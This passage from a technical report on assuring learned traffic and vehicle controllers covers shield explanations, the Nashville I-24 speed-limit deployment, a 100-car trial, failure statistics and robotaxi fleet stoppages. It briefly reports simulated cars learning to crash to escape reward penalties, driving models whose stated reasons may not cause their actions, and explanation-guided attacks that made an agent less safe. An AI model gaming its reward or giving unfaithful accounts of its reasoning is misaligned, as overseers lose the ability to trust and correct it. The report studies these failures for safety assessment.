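The second level is a tree that shows which actions are allowed in situations like the current one. The third traces what would follow from a forbidden action, even if the agent then behaved as safely as possible.

In the passing-loop example, the situation is critical when the eastbound train is in the loop and the westbound train is in block 5, because only one of the two possible moves is safe. The third level would show the dispatcher how the other move ends in a deadlock, and the dispatcher would not need to know how the program computed the shield. Rieder and colleagues report trees that are several orders of magnitude smaller than the shields they explain.

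Explanations of a shield are more trustworthy than explanations of a neural network, because they come from the same formal model as the shield's decisions. But errors in the model also affect the explanations. If the model has the wrong length for the passing loop, its explanations will be wrong even though they are clear.

For a learned policy without a shield, *xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) trains two estimators after the policy has been learned, one to predict each action's reward and one to predict its risk. A chart of the policy then shows whether each action was chosen for safety or for the task. The method covers only a single agent, and its risk estimates were off by up to 33.5%, which is far too inaccurate to compare with a tolerable hazard rate. The charts were more useful for finding weaknesses. Attacks guided by them made one agent about 72% less safe, and the researchers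 then protected it with a shield and a safer policy.

Some driving models generate explanations of their actions in words, for example "slowing down because a pedestrian is about to cross". Gagvani and colleagues cite DriveLM and Alpamayo-R1 as examples of driving systems that use language models, and point out that such explanations do not identify the internal features behind the chosen path. The explanation may be plausible but have had no influence on the braking.

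Suppose a car brakes at a crossing and the model's stated reason is a pedestrian. An inspector can test that reason by changing one thing at a time. If the model writes its reason before it plans, the inspector replaces the sentence with "the road is clear" and leaves the image alone. If the car brakes exactly as before, the sentence did not cause the braking. Next, the inspector edits the pedestrian out of the image. If the car still brakes, the pedestrian was not the only cause, and may not have been a cause at all. The model may have reacted to the crossing's white stripes, for example. A stated reason deserves some trust if the action changes in both tests, over many scenes. Agreement between the sentence and a human's opinion of the scene is much weaker evidence, because a model can learn to write what people expect.

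### Readable from the start or inspected afterwards

Engineers can avoid much of this work by using a readable policy, such as a decision tree, as the controller itself. They then don't have to check how faithfully the tree describes a network, and anything they prove about the tree holds for the system in service. The Ingolstadt result also undermines the usual objection that readable policies perform worse.

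Poupart and colleagues argue instead for inspecting the trained network, which works on any existing system and leaves its performance untouched. They say readable designs are too rigid for complex tasks, often reduce performance, and fail to capture behaviour that emerges between agents. In their view, extracting a tree afterwards does not solve this, because methods such as VIPER struggle to cover the whole of a complex model. But they concede that methods for inspecting networks can produce illusions, that their measures often predict little, and that there is no true explanation to compare the results with.

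Whether to use a readable policy, such as a decision tree, or to inspect a trained network depends mostly on the inputs. Controllers for traffic lights and speed-limit signs use a few named measurements, such as queue lengths and speeds, so engineers should try a decision tree first and use a network only if the tree performs clearly worse. A decision tree won't work for a car that drives from camera images, because no short list of pixel comparisons describes a pedestrian. Engineers can then only inspect the network, and the findings are best used to decide what to test, because inspection can reveal faults but cannot rule them out.

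The German rail planner falls in between, because its inputs have names but describe a branching network of tracks. A decision tree with 16 outcomes would hardly be enough to route 41 trains. Since the interlocking prevents collisions, the inspector's main concern is deadlock, and summaries of which train waits for which would probably help more with that than a decision tree for each train.

These tools have yet to be tested in live traffic. The studies of multi-agent policies described here used simulators and games, and Gagvani and colleagues used recorded drives. The Nashville signs would be a good first test because they are already in service. An inspector could fit a decision tree to their logs and measure how often its predictions match the actions of all 67 controllers at the same time, particularly in the minutes before a queue forms.

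## Moving to live traffic in stages and counting the evidence

The speed-limit signs on Interstate 24 are the first of their kind to run a jointly trained policy outside a simulator, according to Zhang and colleagues. The team moved the policy to live traffic in stages, and each stage could reveal faults that the previous one could not.

### From eight simulated signs to 67 real ones

The motorway carries more than 160,000 vehicles a day on eight to ten lanes, with stop-and-go traffic in the morning rush hour. The signs hang about half a mile apart, 34 westbound towards Nashville and 33 eastbound. Every 30 seconds, each controller receives five numbers: the speed and occupancy (the share of time that vehicles cover a sensor) at its own sensor, the same two measurements for the next sign upstream, and the planned limit for the next sign downstream. It then picks a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or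 70 miles per hour (mph). The reward penalises high limits in congestion, and favours limits that fall smoothly ahead of a queue and high limits where traffic allows them.

| Stage | What ran | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 8 signs on 7 simulated miles, with heavy traffic for an hour and half as much for another | Whether the signs learn to coordinate |
| Test in simulation | 34 signs on a simulated copy of the 17 westbound miles, with several bottlenecks | Whether the policy copes with more signs and new traffic |
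| Open-loop test | Live sensor data, with the chosen limits recorded but not posted | Poor choices on real data |
| Acceptance test | The software connected to the traffic centre's own system and checked against a list | Faults in the connections |
| Closed loop | 67 signs, from 8 March 2024 | How drivers and signs affect each other |

After the open-loop test, the team adjusted the safety guards and tested again until the behaviour was satisfactory. An open-loop test, like a simulation that replays traffic, cannot show how drivers would react to the limits.

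Switching all 67 signs to closed loop on one day was less abrupt because variable limits had been in service since June 2023 under a rule-based program. Drivers and operators were used to them, the hardware had already been running them, and the policy was the main new part. The team kept the rule-based program running in open loop for comparison.

New versions follow the same route. Each runs on live data for about a month at Vanderbilt University, then goes through acceptance testing before the Tennessee Department of Transportation puts it into service. The team had released 16 versions this way by December 2024, and the signs were still in use in 2025.

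### The mask and the guards on a row of signs

Four rules stand between the policy and the drivers. The program works through the signs from the most downstream one backwards.

1. **Mask.** The program removes every limit more than 10 mph above that of the next sign downstream, so drivers never face a drop of more than 10 at a time. The policy picks from what remains.
2. **Speed matching.** If the policy picks 30, or picks 70 on a crowded road, a guard replaces this with the traffic speed rounded up to the next multiple of 10. A replacement for 30 must still respect the 10 mph step.
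3. **Maximum limit.** A guard lowers any limit above the legal maximum for that stretch.
4. **Debounce.** If one sign shows a higher limit than both its neighbours, a guard lowers it to the higher of the two.

In this invented row of signs, drivers pass sign 1 first. They meet a queue at signs 4 and 5 and a smaller slowdown at sign 7. The legal maximum at sign 1 is 65 mph.

| Sign | Traffic speed | Policy's preference | After the mask | After speed matching | Posted |
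|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 65 |
| 2 | 67 | 70 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 58 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 33 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 24 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 6 | 47 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| 7 | 36 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 8 | 66 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Drivers approaching the queue see 65, 60, 50, 40 and 30. Without the mask, sign 3 would have shown 60 before a 40. At sign 6, the debounce guard removes a brief 50 between 30 and 40. In an earlier description of the system, *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, this guard uses the lower of the two neighbouring limits, which would make sign 6 show 30. An assessor would need to know which version is in use.

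The guards enforce traffic regulations and the operators' wishes, but they don't correct every error. Speed matching acts only when the policy picks 30 or 70 mph. If the policy picks 60 where traffic is crawling at 12 mph, and the next sign downstream shows 50 or more, the guards normally don't change the 60. The guards also restrict what the signs can achieve together. Operators want posted limits close to actual speeds so that they can explain them to motorists, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out more exotic patterns for breaking up traffic waves.

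### How often the policy acted unaided

Zhang and colleagues analysed 34 million decisions from the first six months. The table shows the percentage that no guard changed.

| | Westbound, all day | Westbound, morning peak | Eastbound, all day | Eastbound, afternoon peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs with a 70 mph maximum | 98.4 | 93.0 | 97.6 | 86.5 |
| All signs | 81.3 | 78.4 | 87.4 | 84.4 |

The most quoted figure, 98%, is an average over all hours, including nights when traffic flows freely and a limit of 70 is the obvious choice. In the eastbound afternoon peak, when the limits matter most, the guards changed 13.5% of decisions even at signs with the usual maximum. Each sign makes 120 decisions an hour, so the guards made about 16 corrections per sign per hour.

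The second row is lower because all signs share a policy that was trained as if each could post 70. Where the legal maximum is 55 or 65, the policy still outputs 70 in light traffic, and the guard harmlessly lowers it.

The percentages also include masked choices among the policy's own decisions. In the invented row, the guards changed signs 1, 4 and 6, so the other five of the eight decisions would count as unaided, but the policy preferred only three of them, at signs 5, 7 and 8. A high percentage shows that the policy rarely broke the operating rules, but it doesn't measure whether the policy chose good limits.

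### Warnings

A better test is whether drivers receive a warning before they reach slow traffic. Zhang and colleagues used cameras along four miles of the road to reconstruct traffic speeds on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, then sent virtual cars through the reconstructed traffic. If a virtual car dropped below 30 mph between two signs, the first sign should have shown 30 when the car passed it. A warning counted as false if a sign showed 30 but the car never slowed to 40 mph or less before the next sign.

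| Program | Sensor data used to choose the limits | Correct warnings | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | Roadside radar (as in service) | 88.6% | 1.6% |
| Rule-based program | Roadside radar | 74.4% | 1.7% |
| Learned policy | Cameras, averaged over all lanes | 94.0% | 0.8% |
| Learned policy | Cameras, lane by lane | 96.1% | 1.6% |

The learned policy missed warnings for 11.4% of slowdowns, less than half the rule-based program's 25.6%. This is the strongest evidence that the learned policy improves on its predecessor, although the comparison is slightly uneven. Because drivers saw only the learned policy's speed limits, the rule-based program had to respond to traffic that another controller had influenced.

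Almost half of the missed warnings disappear with camera data, so coarse sensor data caused many of the misses. The radar feed averages speeds over 90 seconds, so a sudden slowdown takes time to show up. Engineers could therefore gain more from better sensors than from further training.

The choice of evaluation data matters just as much. When Zhang and colleagues scored the same policy with radar data, it appeared to give 98.0% correct warnings. A slowdown that the radar smooths away is missing from both the policy's input and the data used to score it, so the test cannot count it as a miss. Teams that evaluate a controller with its own sensors risk overlooking failures in the same way.

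The policy also responds quickly to unexpected congestion, such as a queue behind a crash. It reacted within a minute on average, while the rule-based program took 2.15 minutes and the traffic centre's records took more than nine to show an entry. Some staff now treat an unusual drop in the speed limits as a sign of an incident and check the cameras. This helps them find incidents, but if they come to rely on it, they may check later when the policy misses one.

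### What happened to crashes

Zhang and colleagues report in their abstract that the system reduced the crash rate by 26%, but their detailed figures do not show such a fall. The figures compare the year before variable speed limits began in June 2023 with the year after, and separate crashes by whether the nearest sign was showing a reduced limit. For the first year, the team worked out what the signs would have shown.

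| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits reduced | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Limits at their maximum | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total (sum of the two rows) | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

The 26% may be the sum of the 14% fall and the 12% rise. A more defensible calculation treats crashes at maximum limits as a control group, because the signs could not have prevented those:

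(15.8 / 18.4) / (26.5 / 23.6) ≈ 0.76

This is a relative fall of about 24%. Because the year's counts are small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from roughly 2% to 40% if crashes occur independently. Secondary crashes, which follow an earlier crash, halved from about 86 to 43 a year, and that drop is much less likely to be due to chance. Traffic also grew by 6.6%, so the flat total is somewhat better than it looks.

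None of these figures isolates the effect of the learned policy, which controlled the signs for only the last three and a half months of the second year. The rule-based program controlled them before that, so the figures are evidence about variable speed limits in general.

Operators could isolate the policy's effect by switching between the two programs at random, for example week by week. But even if the learned policy prevented 10% of the crashes at reduced limits, a trial would need about 2,800 such crashes to have a good chance of detecting the effect, which would take 15 years at the current rate. Warnings and hard braking are frequent enough to compare within weeks, so they are more practical measures, provided they predict crashes.

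### The measured mismatch with the simulator

*Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* also measures the simulation gap for the signs, using the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average shift in values needed to turn one set of data into another. The paper compares the signs' observations from ten simulated runs with those from ten real days at the westbound peak.

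The simulated runs closely resembled one another, while the real days varied more from one to the next. The distance between simulation and reality was larger than the distances within either group. One known difference is that the sensors updated every minute in training but update every 30 seconds on the road.

The team considers the policy robust to this mismatch because the guards still rarely intervened. The later camera study is better evidence that the policy still worked after the move to live traffic.

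### The 100-car trial

*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier, very different experiment on the same road. For a week in November 2022, the CIRCLES project put 100 partly automated cars into the morning rush hour to save fuel for everyone by smoothing out stop-and-go waves. Each car had a human driver, and the system controlled only its speed.

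The policy was trained as a single agent, with one automated car following a recorded drive on Interstate 24 and 24 simulated human drivers behind it. On the road, each car ran a copy of the trained policy. The cars did not communicate with one another, although a central server sent them target speeds. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers a learned controller for the same road, describes traffic flow as a multi-agent problem, but its controller is also single-agent.

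Early versions show why the reward needs testing as much as the policy. The first reward contained only penalties, for fuel use and acceleration, and the simulated cars learned to crash, presumably because a crash ended the run and stopped the penalties. The crashes stopped after the team lengthened the simulated runs and included in the reward the fuel used by the cars behind.

Another fault appeared in free-flowing traffic, where the controller that worked best in congestion cut average speeds in simulation from 72 mph to 52 mph or less. The team therefore installed two networks, one for speeds below 60 mph and one for higher speeds.

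At first the network set the car's acceleration directly. The final version only set the maximum speed and following gap on the car's factory-fitted adaptive cruise control. The factory system still braked and maintained the gap, so it acted as the safety guard. This gave the network less control but allowed the team to use nearly 100 cars instead of a few. The network no longer received the distance to the car ahead, only whether there was one within about 80 metres.

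A second guard limits the speed setting to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second, and then to between 20 and 73 mph. If a car has averaged 40 mph and the network outputs 60, the setting becomes 45. If the network outputs 20, it becomes 25. The team added this rule after drivers complained about comfort.

The team had earlier tested four cars on the road. During the trial week, it ran new versions on a few cars before giving them to the rest.

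| Day | Cars with the learned controller | Faults recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 5 | Delayed commands; missing or default target speeds; unreliable detection of direction; speed setting of 59 mph at a standstill |
| Tuesday (bad weather) | 8 | None |
| Wednesday | More than 80, and 10 with a test version | Some eastbound cars located as westbound; server offline for about ten minutes |
| Thursday | More than 80, and 10 with a test version | Server slow or silent because one query kept growing |
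| Friday | 100 | None |

Most of these faults lay outside the neural network, in the software and connections around it. For example, the controller was supposed to act only on westbound cars, and its first version judged direction by whether the latitude was rising. When a car stands still in a traffic jam, small errors in its satellite position make the latitude appear to fall, so the controller switches off just when it should help. No analysis of the policy would have found this. All the cars also depended on the server, so its failure affected the whole fleet at once.

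Cameras recorded about 600,000 vehicle tracks each morning. On the three days when most of the fleet ran the learned controller, speeds varied less and estimated fuel use per second was lower close behind a controlled car than further back. Jang and colleagues also fitted ellipses to the speeds and accelerations of Friday's slower traffic. The ellipse for cars within 300 metres of a controlled car had an area about 16% smaller than the ellipse for cars 300 to 600 metres behind.

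Jang and colleagues could not conclude how the controlled cars affected traffic, because nobody knows what traffic would have been like without them. They reject comparisons between days because traffic varies too much, and the only day without a large automated fleet had bad weather. Comparing cars by their distance from a controlled car could also mislead, because if controlled cars were closer together in dense traffic, the cars near them would drive slowly and steadily anyway.

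The fuel measure is harder to interpret because average speed was also lower close behind the controlled cars. Suppose a car at 30 metres per second burns 2 grams of fuel a second, and a car at 10 metres per second burns 1 gram. The slower car uses half as much fuel per second but 50% more per metre. Lower fuel use per second therefore does not by itself show that anyone saved fuel on the journey. Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary and say further analysis could change them.

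The trial provides almost no evidence about crashes. If 100 cars had averaged 30 mph for three hours on each of three mornings, they would have covered 27,000 miles. At the usual US rate of one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, that distance would produce about 0.05 crashes on average.

### The rule of three

How much can a record without failures prove? If failures occur independently at a rate of p per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is

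e^(−p × n)

This chance falls to 5% when p × n is about 3. Driving n miles without a failure therefore gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in a report for the RAND Corporation called *Driving to Safety*, applied it to road deaths. US drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time, so a fleet would need

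3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show that it is at least as safe. That would take 100 cars more than 12 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. A single death raises the requirement.

| Deaths recorded | Miles needed for the same claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Even a much safer fleet can fail this test: one whose true death rate is half the human rate has only a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. Measuring the rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below a limit, requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

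The same rule applies to hours. Demonstrating a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4, takes 3 × 10⁸ hours without such a failure. That is 34,000 years of continuous operation for one train, or 34 years for 1,000 trains. Railways therefore rely on proofs, redundancy and strict development methods for functions that must meet such a rate, instead of trying to demonstrate it in service.

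In the first six months, 67 Nashville signs accumulated about 296,000 hours. Even if none of them posted a dangerous limit in that time, the rule of three gives a rate below 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ per sign per hour, which is only about the upper edge of SIL 1.

The rule also applies to each stage of a release. If five cars drive for three hours each without a fault, those 15 hours rule out only faults that occur more often than about once in five hours. Staged release is a good way to catch frequent faults before they affect many vehicles, but a fault that occurs once in 10,000 hours will normally pass through the early stages unnoticed.

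### Shared policies and software updates

The calculation for the signs assumes that each hour at each sign is a separate test, which is too generous for neighbours that share a policy and a traffic jam. A common approximation for the number of independent hours is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where n is the total, m is the number of agents observed together, and r is the correlation between them, from 0 for unrelated agents to 1 for identical results. With 67 signs and a correlation of just 0.1, the 296,000 hours shrink to about 39,000. With a correlation of 1, only the 4,416 hours on the clock remain.

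Robotaxis spread over several cities encounter more varied situations, so their miles are closer to independent. Some events, such as a mobile network failure, still affect the whole fleet at once, and a thousand cars driving for one day provide only one day of evidence about those events.

Software updates raise a different problem, because some of the recorded miles were driven by software that is no longer in use. If a fleet drives 12 million miles between updates and the count restarts with each version, it will never reach 275 million. If the operator instead adds the miles from all versions together, it is assuming that no update introduces a new danger.

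A compromise is to give older miles less weight. If each version's miles count for a share w of those of its successor, the total levels off at

12 million / (1 − w)

| Share kept at each update (w) | Miles that count in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 million |
| 0.5 | 24 million |
| 0.9 | 120 million |
| 0.95 | 240 million |
| 0.96 | 300 million |

The fleet can reach 275 million only if each update preserves about 96% of the earlier evidence. That figure needs justification, so the operator can run old recordings through the new version and count how many decisions change. If 99.99% stay the same, most of the record is still relevant, and testers can concentrate on the decisions that changed. But as with a decision tree's fidelity, the few decisions that differ may be the dangerous ones, and one change can lead to others.

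### Robotaxi crash records

Robotaxis have by far the largest record of any system discussed here. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo employees, compares the company's driving without a human driver up to January 2025 with human driving on similar roads in the same places. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused an injury, set off an airbag or led to a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent (confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more frequent than with human drivers.

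Critics have several reasons for caution. Waymo employees wrote the study and the mileage data comes from the company, although the crash reports go to the US road safety regulator and are public. The human benchmark depends on an estimate of how many crashes people never report. It also includes drunk, tired and speeding drivers, but some critics think robotaxis should be compared with sober, attentive drivers.

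Only a very large error in the benchmark would reverse the main result. If the true human rate at intersections were half the study's figure, the reduction would still be 92%, or 74% at the lower end of the interval. The evidence for fewer injury crashes is therefore strong, but it applies to the roads and cities in the study and to an average over many software versions.

Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, has repeatedly warned that robotaxis have not driven far enough to support claims about fatal crashes, and this is true of the fleet in this study. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as those drivers would have had a 54% chance of recording no deaths. Fewer injuries probably mean fewer deaths, but rare, severe crashes may have different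 causes from common ones. A flaw in shared software that appears once in 100 million miles could double the number of deaths while leaving the injury figures almost unchanged.

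## Monitoring a fleet in service for failures that many agents share

Crash statistics measure how cars drive individually, so they barely reflect an evening when a hundred cars stop in traffic together. Robotaxi fleets had three large stoppages between December 2025 and July 2026. The cars involved share software but drive individually. An assessor's main questions are whether the operator could have noticed the problem sooner and how it could have limited the number of stopped cars.

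### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car first sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog.

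Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Requests rose far above usual at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended service at about 5:55. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some of which had other causes, such as traffic jams. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and crews retrieved the remaining cars, about 60 in all. A Waymo spokesperson also blamed poor local connectivity for some of the delays, according to a press report reposted by Lightsource.

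*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, lists 42 reported incidents, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew heading to a burning building. In seven incidents, cars blocked public transport. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, probably because empty cars returning to the depot had to cross the same dark junctions as cars with passengers.

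In its summary of a city hearing on the event in March 2026, SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo's figure is the number of stops, not cars. Waymo apologised at the hearing but declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic, the ratio of remote staff to cars, or when it would have more capacity. The city also has no access to the locations of the stops, which Waymo treats as confidential.

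### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, had about 400 cars in Wuhan, according to Sing Tao Headline's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026). At about 9 p.m. on 31 March, many of them stopped in the road. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reports that a traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* describes passengers who could open the doors but were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road.

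One passenger told reporters that his emergency calls did not connect. After nearly two hours, the car drove itself to the edge of the road, according to HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*. Police reported no injuries, but 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) mentions several rear-end collisions.

The police cited only a "system failure". NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters, reports a preliminary finding that Baidu engineers had ordered moving cars to stop in place so that they could collect data. 凤凰网科技 writes, without naming a source, that the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers and stopped as programmed. The first explanation is better sourced, but neither is confirmed. The car that later drove to the roadside evidently still had working driving functions, which is consistent with both explanations.

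Investigators were due to finish their report by the end of May, but it does not seem to be public. Baidu's cars returned to some suburbs in August, but in September FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that the company had still not disclosed the cause or what it had corrected. China also stopped issuing new robotaxi permits after the event. San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reported in July that authorisations had resumed.

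### San Francisco, 4 July 2026

After a fireworks show near the Golden Gate Bridge, crowds and road closures brought traffic to a standstill. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports dozens of stranded Waymo cars, while SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* puts the number at around a dozen. Some sat so long that their batteries ran out, and crews had to tow them.

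At one corner, a disabled Waymo held up a line of other Waymos, which waited behind it instead of driving around. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026), which relays this from the San Francisco Chronicle, adds that human drivers further back were slow to realise they had to overtake. Waymo attributed the disruption to extreme congestion and said its roadside team had cleared the cars quickly. Barmann's *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (2026) reports that the mayor took the matter to the state. Waymo's statement did not explain why the first car failed or why the others waited.

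### Where the causes lie

Nobody has publicly traced any of the three stoppages to a learned policy.

| Stoppage | Conventional software or operations | Learned policy | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, December | A rule that cars wait for confirmation, and too little staff capacity for the surge | No evidence | Why a car asks at one dark signal and not at another; how much poor connectivity contributed |
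| Wuhan | A command from engineers, or a programmed response to a lost connection | No evidence | Which explanation is right; why some cars stopped and others did not |
| San Francisco, July | Cars in a closed-off, crowded area without enough charge for a long wait | Possibly the choice to wait behind a stopped car | Whether a learned or a hand-written component made that choice |

Philip Koopman called the December event a failure of operational management, not of the software in the cars (Fortune, 2025). Waymo's account supports him, since the company says it adopted the confirmation rule out of caution during early deployment and is now adapting it to the fleet's current size. Proofs about the policy or inspection of its network would not have revealed this problem, because the rule was harmless until many cars needed confirmation at the same time.

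### Why many stops are worse than one

A robotaxi that cannot continue normally tries to reach a "minimal risk condition", which often means stopping. This is a sensible fallback for one car on a quiet street, because other drivers can pass it, an ambulance can take the next street, and someone can come to retrieve it.

Each of these remedies works less well when many cars stop. Two cars side by side can block a street that one would only narrow, and the next street may be blocked too. Crews also have to get through the traffic jam that the stopped cars have caused. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, puts the average time to resolve a blockage at about 20 minutes, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*. At that rate, ten crews would need more than three hours to clear 100 cars. On a fast road like the one in Wuhan, even one stationary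 car is dangerous, and each additional one increases the risk of a collision.

### An invented example: 100 cars with a shared cause

Suppose a fleet has 100 cars, and each stops in traffic on one night in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the fleet has an average of one stop every ten nights.

Now suppose that 10% of each car's stops come from a cause that halts all the cars together, such as a failed server. Engineers call this share the beta factor. Each car still stops once in 1,000 nights, but it stops for the shared reason once in

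1,000 / 0.1 = 10,000 nights

or about 27 years.

| | Independent failures | 10% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Stops per car | One in 1,000 nights | One in 1,000 nights |
| Stops in the fleet over 10,000 nights | 1,000, mostly one at a time | About 900, mostly one at a time, plus 100 on a single night |
| Ten or more cars stop on the same night | Once in 6 × 10¹⁶ nights | Once in 10,000 nights |

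An operator that reports only the average number of stops per car would report the same figure in both cases. A few years without a fleet-wide stop is also weak evidence that there is no common cause, because even with one, the fleet has a 90% chance of getting through its first three years without such a stop. By the rule of three, the operator would need 82 years without one to show with 95% confidence that fleet-wide stops are rarer than once in 27 years. Across an industry with 27 such fleets in different cities, that rate would mean about one fleet-wide stop a year.

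Operators can reduce the damage by dividing the fleet into groups that share as few servers, phone networks, software versions and other components as possible. With four fully separate groups, one group or another would stop about every seven years, but only 25 cars would stop each time.

### An invented example: six requests and four answers

Suppose remote staff can answer four requests a minute, and a power cut raises the number arriving from two a minute to six. The backlog then grows by two a minute. A new request has to wait for the backlog ahead of it, which takes

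wait = backlog / 4

| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 2.5 minutes |
| 15 | 30 | 7.5 minutes |
| 30 | 60 | 15 minutes |
| 55 | 110 | 27.5 minutes |

Waymo took about 55 minutes to suspend its service after the surge began, although the other numbers in this example are not Waymo's. The delay also outlasts the surge. If arrivals fall to three a minute after half an hour, the backlog shrinks by only one a minute and takes another hour to clear.

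Hiring 50% more staff would raise capacity from four requests a minute to six, just enough to stop the backlog from growing. Reducing the number of requests works better. If sending the cars data about the power cut halves requests to three a minute, the existing staff can keep up. Waymo has since introduced a way to mark a region as blacked out for this purpose.

The example leaves out two effects. A waiting car cannot send a second request, so a small fleet runs out of new requests and the backlog levels off. But a car that waits in a junction blocks other cars, which may then need help.

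### Smith's argument for treating the fleet as one system

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, points out that robotaxis blocked other robotaxis during the December power cut. He argues that the remedy may be to free particular cars before others. This is difficult if the driving software and the remote staff treat each car as independent instead of as part of a larger system.

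In the invented queue, the order in which staff answer requests matters. Suppose ten cars stand in a line and the first car's request has 40 others ahead of it. Staff who answer requests in order of arrival will reach it after ten minutes. If they answer it first, all ten cars can move. Smith suspected that operators were bad at ranking requests when they had more than they could handle, but said this was speculation. Waymo later described a backlog, which is consistent with his suspicion but does not establish whether poor ranking made the delays worse.

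Smith also argues that not every stop should count as a minimal risk condition, and he has proposed a minimum standard for the term. If a car waiting for help pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, he says, it is arguably a level 3 system, which relies on a person to take over, rather than a level 4 system, which does not. He and the legal scholar Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and blocked roads.

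Waymo replied in its filing that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission to address with new rules, and that its cars recognised and handled the vast majority of dark signals. It also listed improvements: an automatic alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, a way to mark blacked-out regions, and a 24-hour incident team. At the March hearing it added a system for triaging operational problems to this list. Baidu did not immediately comment on the Wuhan stoppage, and two competitors, Pony.ai and WeRide, said their own services were running normally.

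Waymo has conceded Smith's point in practice, since most of its improvements use information from the whole fleet to change what individual cars do. But more than six months after the power cut, its cars still lined up behind a disabled one.

However, a central server that can move every car out of the way can also stop them all, which may have happened in Wuhan. It is probably best to coordinate requests, routes and recovery centrally while keeping each car able to leave a live lane without outside help. A draft Chinese standard from June 2026 would similarly require each car to be able to handle a weak connection or failed remote help with its own systems, according to 凤凰网科技.

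### What to monitor

Operators monitor a fleet by looking for patterns across cars, since each car may appear normal on its own. Waymo, for example, has an alert for surges in requests, and operators have several other useful signals.

**Unfamiliar inputs.** A program can compare what each car observes with its training data and flag anything far outside it. Such a detector might have missed the San Francisco power cut, because the cars had encountered single dark signals before. The number of dark signals was unusual, so the program has to count across the fleet. Suppose a detector raises a false alarm in 1% of minutes for each of 100 cars. The fleet then averages one false alarm a minute. If the cars' false alarms were independent, eight or more would occur in the same minute only about once in 12 weeks, so staff should investigate at once when that happens.

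Operators should compare how often guards act with the rate at the same hour on earlier days. On the eastbound signs near Nashville with the usual maximum limit, guards changed 13.5% of decisions in the afternoon peak but only 2.4% over the whole day. An alarm set at 5% would go off every afternoon, while one set at 15% could miss a fivefold increase at night. Separate rates for each software version help show whether an update caused a rise.

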